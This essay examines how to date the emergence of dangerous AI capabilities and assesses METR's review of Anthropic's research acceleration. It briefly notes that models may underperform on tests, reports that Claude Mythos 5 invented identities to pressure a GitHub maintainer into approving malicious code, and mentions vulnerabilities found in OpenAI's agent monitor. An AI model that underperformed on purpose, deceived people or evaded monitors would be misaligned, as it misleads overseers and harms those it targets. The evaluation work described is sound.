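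An AI ability may not have emerged on any particular day, even for someone who has all the developer's records. This differs from the Soviet atomic bomb test of 1949, which had a definite date even though the Americans found out later.

### One model, several dates

Here is an invented record of a model whose parameters stay the same after training.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 December | Training ends |
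| 15 December | The company's staff begin using the model |
| 20 January | The model fails a hacking test for the last time |
| 10 February | The company releases the model |
| 9 June | The model passes the test for the first time, with a new scaffold and a larger budget |
| 23 June | Testers rule out cheating and work out what the result means |

The date of the crossing depends on what it means for a model to have an ability. On one view, a model has an ability if any scaffold could bring it out, including one not yet built. The parameters that passed in June existed on 1 December, so on this view the crossing happened by then. It may have happened earlier, since a partly trained version of the model might have passed too.

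On another view, a model has an ability only when somebody could bring it out with existing methods. The crossing then falls between 20 January and 9 June, provided the January testers used the best methods available. If they used a weak scaffold, a proper test might have succeeded as early as 1 December, when training ended, so the interval has to start there. This view is more useful to governments, because an attacker can't use a scaffold that doesn't exist yet. A model may also perform below its real ability on a test, which would make the January failure even weaker evidence that the ability was missing.

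An ability is harder to date if testers trained the model further before finding it. If the June testers had shown the model a few dozen examples of the answer format, it probably already had the ability at release. But if they had trained it on thousands of worked attacks, they may have taught it something new, in which case it was the retrained model that crossed the threshold. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes formal definitions for distinguishing these cases.

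A model's first success can also come from luck. If a model succeeds in 2% of attempts at a task, there is a 90% chance that five attempts will all fail (0.98⁵). If testers repeat those five attempts every month for a year, they have a 70% chance of seeing at least one success, though neither the model nor the test has changed. A threshold should therefore specify a success rate and a number of attempts.

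### Start, end or whole interval

Suppose forecasters expected the first crossing on 1 May, with a 90% range from 1 February to 1 August. Suppose also that two governments have promised to send notices within three days. The table applies three dating rules to the interval from 20 January to 9 June.

| Date of the crossing | Compared with the forecast | Notice due |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the interval | 101 days early, a surprise of 1.1 | 23 January |
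| End of the interval | 39 days late, so not unexpected | 12 June |
| Whole interval | Unclear, with about a 9% chance of being unexpected | 12 June, stating both dates |

The surprise in the first row is 101 days divided by the 89 days between 1 February and 1 May. The 9% in the last row is the share of the interval that comes before the forecast range, which is 12 of 140 days. This assumes that the crossing was equally likely on every day of the interval.

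Dating by the start would set a deadline that no company could meet, because it would have passed four and a half months before the company knew of the ability. It would also punish companies for retesting, because one that never retested would never learn that it was late. Dating by the end sets a deadline that companies can meet, but they can postpone it by delaying the test or testing with a small budget. Counting from 23 June would be worse still, because it would reward slow analysis.

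The governments could use different dates for different purposes. The deadline could run from the first pass, or from the day the developer can no longer rule out that the model has crossed the threshold, which is the standard OpenAI applied to Astra. To judge whether the gain was unexpected, they could use the whole interval and accept that the answer will sometimes be "unclear". The notice should then describe the scaffold and budget used at both ends of the interval, so that the other side can judge how much the January failure proves.

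### What better elicitation is worth

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put very different improvements on one scale:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

The gain from an improvement can be measured by how many times more training compute the model would have needed to reach the same score without it. Most of the techniques reviewed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than twentyfold. For example, Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, while teaching Toolformer to use the tools took only about 0.1% as much compute as its original training.

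On that test, such a gain is far larger than the fourfold increase that used to trigger a new round of safety tests at Anthropic. But many of these gains are narrow. Training on instructions and human ratings was worth more than a 3,900-fold increase for following instructions, but it didn't help on many other language tests. Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other people's papers and had little confidence in any single figure.

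In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of one set of hacking tasks only after AISI raised the limit for each task from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

A larger token budget also made a big difference on AISI's simulated attack on a company network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* compares runs of up to 10 million and up to 100 million tokens, and models kept completing more steps as the budget grew. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million tokens would have seen every model fail to finish, including Mythos Preview.

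Long tasks need more tokens, so a fixed token limit cuts them off first. AISI estimates that an agent needs millions of tokens for work that takes a person an hour, and billions for a week's work. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' time horizon for hacking from roughly 2 hours to 14. That is about 2.8 doublings (log₂(14 ÷ 2)), or about 13 months of progress at AISI's earlier doubling time of 4.7 months. The trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit, because newer models make better use of the extra tokens.

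AISI still uses the smaller limit for its published trend. Without a limit, the best models succeed so often on its tasks that AISI can't calculate a horizon, and a constant limit keeps old and new models comparable.

Larger budgets don't help everywhere. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic the same simple scaffold and much larger budgets than usual.

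| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks using typed commands) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
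| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only twelve problems. The two software benchmarks already had large budgets, so there is less to gain from increasing them. HealthBench is harder to explain, since its usual budget is tiny.

Even there, the result depends on how the model is allowed to use its tokens. Letting models submit more than one answer raised HealthBench performance by 14 points. But McFadyen and colleagues counted the best answer a model gave, and in real use someone would have to identify it. They tested only one scaffold, so they treat their results as a lower bound on what models can do.

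### Two scores on the same day

The scaffold can matter even more than the budget. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, published two very different results for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* on the day OpenAI began releasing the model.

Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. It scored 99.9% with a second scaffold, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The second scaffold also cost less to run, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. Astra still scored 96.7% with the second scaffold when its reasoning was set to "none".

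ARC Prize will report both kinds of score from now on. The standard-scaffold score is better for measuring progress against a trend, because it tests every company's model the same way. The other score is better for judging danger, because an attacker would use whatever scaffold works best.

Many people instead compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the standard scaffold, and so attributed the whole 92-point gap to the new model. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage made the same comparison.

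Retesting the old model with the new scaffold would show how much of the gain came from the scaffold rather than the model. OpenAI did something similar in July. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, without retraining, once it could keep its reasoning and condense long conversations. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but it also uses both features in its own products.

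If the same change also multiplied Sol's score on the private games by 2.9, Sol would have scored about 22.5% on them. The table uses that estimate.

| Scaffold | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain from the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.8% | 62.7% | 54.9 points |
| Preserved reasoning | About 22.5% | 99.9% | About 77 points |
| Gain from the scaffold | About 15 points | 37.2 points | |

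The scaffold seems to have helped the stronger model more, so its share of the 92 points could be 15 or 37. Subtracting one fixed amount for better tools would hide this difference, so officials should ask for all four scores. Either way, most of the gap came from the new model, so Astra was a large advance on this test, though smaller than the popular comparison suggested.

### Could older models already find the flaws?

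According to Epoch AI, the startup AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the software flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's skill. If they can, part of the ability may already have existed in publicly downloadable models when people noticed it in April 2026.

Other evidence supports this. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited software library, had reportedly used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview. It found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it was much better than the earlier tools. Serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations rose to 262% above their 2025 level in May, but this may be because Anthropic's partners searched much harder after it offered them up to $100 million in credits for using its models.

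Recognising a flaw is easier than finding one. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of which contain a flaw. A small model might recognise eight of the ten but also wrongly flag 5% of the sound functions. Engineers would have to check about 500 false reports to find the eight real flaws. If a better model found the same eight but wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the sound functions, they would have about ten false reports to check. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview is better at finding flaws largely because it has a lower rate of false alarms, which it achieves partly by building working attacks to confirm flaws.

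AISLE's claim also covers only recognising flaws, so it could justify an earlier date for that ability but not for exploiting flaws. To find out how much earlier, evaluators could run the small models over entire programs, with the same budget as Mythos Preview, and count the false alarms.

### Leaving room below the threshold

Davidson and colleagues suggested a *safety buffer*, in which protections begin at a lower level of ability than the one considered dangerous. In a formula,

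trigger level = danger threshold − expected elicitation gain − test error

A threshold of 170 on some index becomes a trigger of 163 if testers expect better tools to add 4 points before the next test and the test error is 3 points. If scores rise 15 points a year, this 7-point buffer brings the notice forward by 5.6 months. A wider buffer would catch more late discoveries, but it would also flag more models that never become dangerous.

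Weak tests need very wide buffers. On AISI's figures, a government that feared a 14-hour horizon but tested with 2.5 million tokens would have to set its trigger at 2 hours. It would be better to test with 50 million tokens, which AISI found cost only about $10 per attempt on average. The buffer would then have to cover only larger budgets, untried methods and falling prices, since an attack that is too expensive today may be affordable next year with the same model and scaffold.

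### Forecasting later gains

Officials could use a forecast to set the size of the buffer. AISI found that success on its hacking tasks rises by roughly the same amount each time the token budget doubles. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. Those budgets are log₂(50 ÷ 2) ≈ 4.6 doublings apart, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. The model would cross a 20% threshold at about 14 million tokens.

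A tester who could run only the two smallest token budgets would measure about 5% at 2 million tokens and 10.4% at 4 million, and could extend the line to 50 million. But if each measurement had an independent margin of 2 points, the forecast would be 30%, plus or minus 12 points. The curve might also flatten before 50 million tokens. AISI is working on better methods and considers it an open question whether small runs can predict large ones.

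Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tried to forecast what post-training can achieve. Using thousands of open-weight models, they estimated a ceiling for each amount of pretraining compute, set so that 98% of post-trained models score below it:

ceiling = y₀ + H × σ(a + b × log₁₀ C)

C is pretraining compute, σ is the S-shaped curve used for the ECI, and the other letters are constants fitted separately for each test. Zhang and colleagues fitted the ceiling to models from one period and checked it on models from the next period, usually three months later. On four of six tests, the share of new models below the ceiling stayed within two percentage points of 98%.

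The ceiling for mathematics kept rising. For models with 13 billion parameters, it went from about 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest models in the data. Some of that rise may come from better pretraining, because the calculation held the number of parameters fixed but not the amount of training compute. A buffer based on past gains might work for factual knowledge but be far too small for mathematics. None of the six tests covered hacking.

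### Retesting on a schedule

Regular retests limit how long an ability can go unnoticed. If the company in the invented example had retested its model on 20 April with the best tools then available, it would either have found the ability seven weeks earlier or narrowed the interval from 140 days to 50. Anthropic's old six-month rule had a similar purpose.

The computing is cheap by government standards. At $10 an attempt, five attempts at each of AISI's 71 short hacking tasks would cost about $3,550 per model, or $71,000 for twenty old models. Staff time and maintaining the old models would add to that. Testers could also run an extra round whenever someone publishes a much better scaffold or token prices fall sharply.

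Later testers would need good records of the earlier tests. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 published sources of benchmark results and found that 42 gave no token limit. Without that figure, a later tester can't tell whether a higher score comes from a larger token budget. It would also help to repeat the old test exactly before trying new tools.

Testers should also record which version of a model they used. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested finished the simulated attack on a company in three of ten attempts. Anthropic then supplied a newer version, which finished it in six of ten. Someone who saw only the model's name might think that AISI had discovered a latent ability in an unchanged model.

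Scheduled tests offer much less protection once a developer has released a model's parameters. Davidson and colleagues pointed out that few organisations can afford to train a frontier model, but many can improve one. They cited an estimate that GPT-4's training compute cost $50 million. Further training at 0.01% to 1% of that would cost between $5,000 and $500,000.

The first successful test of an open-weight model might happen on a stranger's computer, and the stranger may have no duty to report it. Governments would learn when the interval ended only after somebody published a result, and by then the developer could not withdraw the model. The buffer for such a model has to cover every improvement that people might make after release, so the developer needs to apply it before publishing the parameters.

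## What outsiders can check when the best models are unreleased

Companies also build models that outsiders can't test at all. If those are much better than the released ones, a trend line drawn from public scores can look steady even though the best models are well above it. Suppose a company's models have improved by 12 points a year. The company then doubles its pace but gives the better models only to its own staff. After six months, its released models are still on the old trend line, while its best internal model is 6 points above it, a lead equal to six months of progress at the old rate.

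The best evidence on whether this has happened is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any change was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it.

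Anthropic gave METR most of the data it asked for. The list quoted by thezvi (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*) includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute, headcount, and forecasts of how a future model would perform. METR also held about 15 interviews, which left out particularly sensitive topics. It did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not offered the chance (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*), so the benchmark scores are Anthropic's own.

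The date each model became available to most Anthropic employees was useful. Unreleased models have no launch date, so this date puts them on the same timeline as the others.

METR found that scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also considered evidence it could not publish, and judged overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the team agreed with this judgement.

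The 95% range understates the uncertainty because it covers only the errors in each model's score. Other assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations from METR, that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the first is right and the earlier rate should have been 25% higher, the ratio of 1.9 would fall to about 1.5.

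The tests may also overstate the newer models' abilities. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR cautions the speed-up may apply only to tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, not to messier work.

### With and without the unreleased models

Someone who looks only at released models can argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and then continued at the old rate. That was Anthropic's own reading in June. The table compares this one-time jump with a lasting speedup. The middle column keeps the lead at Mythos Preview's 5.1 months. The last column assumes that scores have risen at 1.9 times the old rate since October 2025, so the lead grows by 0.9 months every month.

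| Date | Lead over the old trend after a single jump | Lead at 1.9 times the old rate |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 5.1 months | 5.4 months |
| June 2026 | 5.1 months | 7.2 months |
| October 2026 | 5.1 months | 10.8 months |

In April, a single jump and a lasting change were almost impossible to tell apart, and Mythos 5's score in June fitted a single jump better. Most of the evidence for a lasting change comes from models that finished training later. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October.

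Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

A foreign government that relied on the single-jump account would have underestimated Anthropic's best model by almost six months in October. But the error could be much smaller. If progress ran at 1.5 times the old rate, the bottom of METR's range, the lead in October would be six months, barely more than after a single jump.

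### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute did not start growing faster, so faster compute growth can't explain the change. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this figure uncertain. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

The interviews suggest how AI might help, but staff did not agree on how much it contributed to the speed-up. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

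Informal polls on Slack, the company's internal chat, gave a much larger number. Staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats this as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and higher individual productivity doesn't speed up the whole company by as much. METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training.

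### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic sets its danger threshold for this risk at AI speeding up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In its public statements during 2026, Anthropic described AI as steadily closer to that threshold.

In February, Anthropic's Risk Report concluded that the risk from automated research was acceptably low. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and found that it did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. In April, Anthropic had judged that Mythos Preview less than doubled the pace of progress.

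The August Risk Report again put the effect below a factor of two, but Anthropic was less confident in that judgement because its most concrete tests had become too easy, according to Benzinga (2026). METR also saw a private version of the report. Brinsa reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

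METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on the same day as the main assessment. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which it calls an early warning. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but describes the investigation as her colleagues' work. thezvi quotes her as saying, more strongly, that the threshold appears to have been crossed.

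The answer depends partly on what one compares. METR's ratio compares Anthropic's pace today with its pace in 2024 and 2025. Anthropic's August statement, as Benzinga describes it, compares today's pace with what it would be today without AI. If r is METR's ratio and s is the share of the increase due to AI, then

speed-up from AI = r ÷ (1 + (1 − s) × (r − 1))

If Anthropic works at twice its old pace (r = 2) and AI accounts for 80% of the increase (s = 0.8), it would work at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. AI therefore multiplies its pace by 2 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.7. For AI alone to double the pace, r would have to be about 2.7 if s is 0.8, or exactly 2 if AI accounts for the whole increase. Outsiders can tell from the published evidence that AI alone has come close to doubling Anthropic's pace, but not whether it has done so.

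Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, replied on the day of publication that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to tell by how much. In the statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he didn't say whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, but he promised a company report within weeks that would cover this.

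### Who was surprised

METR was surprised, because its researchers had thought a marked acceleration unlikely. They reasoned that new ideas get harder to find and that progress depends on adding computing power, so a company could speed up without faster growth in computing only if something else grew remarkably. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

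Other outside estimates were also modest. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, estimated that AI made research engineering, only one part of research, 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026 and about 1.6 times as fast by the spring. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* found it very unlikely that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having its technical staff do everything four times as fast.

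At least one METR researcher had reached a higher figure from public data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, and warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In July, Kwa (2026) put the eightfold increase into several standard economic models, assuming the new code was as good as the old. All implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Some of his colleagues disagreed, but he was right that something large had changed.

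thezvi was not surprised either, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their work. On this occasion, people who believed the companies did better than those who discounted their claims. That is a poor general rule, because the companies have reasons to exaggerate. Nor does the report prove the cautious forecasters wrong. METR would not be surprised by a ratio of 1.3, which is the top of Greenblatt's range.

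Public substitutes for internal data, such as revenue, can suggest an acceleration where there is none. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Much of this apparent acceleration could come from Anthropic's growing share of the total. Suppose one company earns $10 million and grows tenfold a year, while another earns $90 million and grows threefold. Their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year and 4.9-fold in the second, though neither company's growth rate has changed.

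### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose the removals and to state which conclusions depended on the missing material. Bot Mutiny lists the main gaps as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

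The missing details on bottlenecks matter to anyone setting a baseline for next year. METR saw no evidence of a shortage of ideas, computing power or data that would stop further progress within 12 months. It isn't confident in this, because its view changed several times as it learned more, and outsiders can't see the information that changed it.

Outsiders also have to trust METR's independence. METR takes no payment from the companies it studies, but it accepts free use of their models. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR concedes that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion.

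McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check. He argues that the details are commercially valuable and would give other companies a "roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the danger METR worries about. This is a good argument for hiding methods but a weaker one for hiding results. METR's public chart includes points for the unreleased models, so Anthropic seems to have judged that it could reveal some scores without revealing how it achieved them.

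### Access that would make a baseline checkable

A company could publish each internal model's index score, the margin of error and the date most staff could first use the model. Anyone could then calculate how many months ahead of trend the model was. Anthropic's system cards and METR's chart already provide some of this information, and OpenAI has published its log-perplexity series. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has promised to report every internal model on a fixed schedule. A company that wants to hide the size of its lead from rivals might prefer to give the figures to its own government first and publish them a few months later.

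**Forecasts registered before training**

METR has seen Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. If Anthropic gives it access again when that model is finished, METR could say whether the result fell within the forecast range without publishing the result or the forecast. That would tell another government whether the developer had been surprised. Anthropic has not said it will allow this. The closest commitments are OpenAI's 2023 promise to register forecasts and the EU's requirement to estimate when models will reach risk tiers, but neither gives outsiders a forecast of a model's scores that they can later check.

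Embedded evaluators, who work for an outside organisation but spend all year inside a company, could keep their information current. METR's verdict on the models of 15 July appeared 113 days later. If Anthropic were progressing at twice its earlier pace, it would have made as much progress in that time as it used to make in more than seven months. Anthropic promised in September to admit embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. McCandlish describes METR's investigation as separate from Anthropic's promise, so the investigation doesn't show that Anthropic has started admitting them.

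OpenAI has already allowed a shorter visit for a different purpose. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found vulnerabilities, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected systems in use. METR has not verified this, but evaluators who were still there could have.

**A third party could rerun the tests.** Anthropic ran the tests behind METR's 1.9, most of which were its own, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors like fast progress, so an independent check of the scores would be useful. METR already evaluates some models around the time of their release, and its *Featured Research* page includes a September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, but outsiders rarely test models that a company keeps for itself.

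An auditor could rerun a random sample of the tests instead of all of them. Suppose a company reports results on several hundred tests and has inflated 5% of them. If the auditor picks 40 at random after the company has submitted its scores, the chance of including at least one inflated result is about 1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%. To rerun the tests under the same conditions, the auditor would need the original scaffold and token budget.

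### Objections from secrecy and security

Giving outside evaluators more access to unreleased models also lets more people learn a company's secrets. An evaluator with notes on several leading developers would be an attractive target for spies, and one who later joined a competitor could bring valuable knowledge even without copying any files. Companies can reduce these risks by keeping the data and models on their own computers and limiting each evaluator to one developer. But evaluators who see only one company can't easily tell whether its progress is unusual.

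Running the tests can be dangerous too. Anthropic says that during an AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer on the code-sharing site GitHub into approving malicious code. Bot Mutiny reports that AISI has found no evidence of harm outside the test. A third party that tests stronger, unreleased models needs containment at least as good as the developer's, which is a reason to test on the developer's premises.

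A government could demand the evidence that the public can't see. thezvi backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and wants Congress to obtain METR's full report. That would give American officials a better baseline, but Chinese officials would still have to trust a summary written by an American organisation and edited by an American company. Chinese officials could ask for their own evaluator, but Anthropic would have strong commercial reasons to refuse and the US government would probably forbid it.

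A narrower exchange might be possible. Each government could have its own evaluators check its developers' internal scores, then tell the other only whether any model had exceeded an agreed trend line. Neither side would learn the other's methods or exact scores, but neither could detect a false report unless the model was later released.
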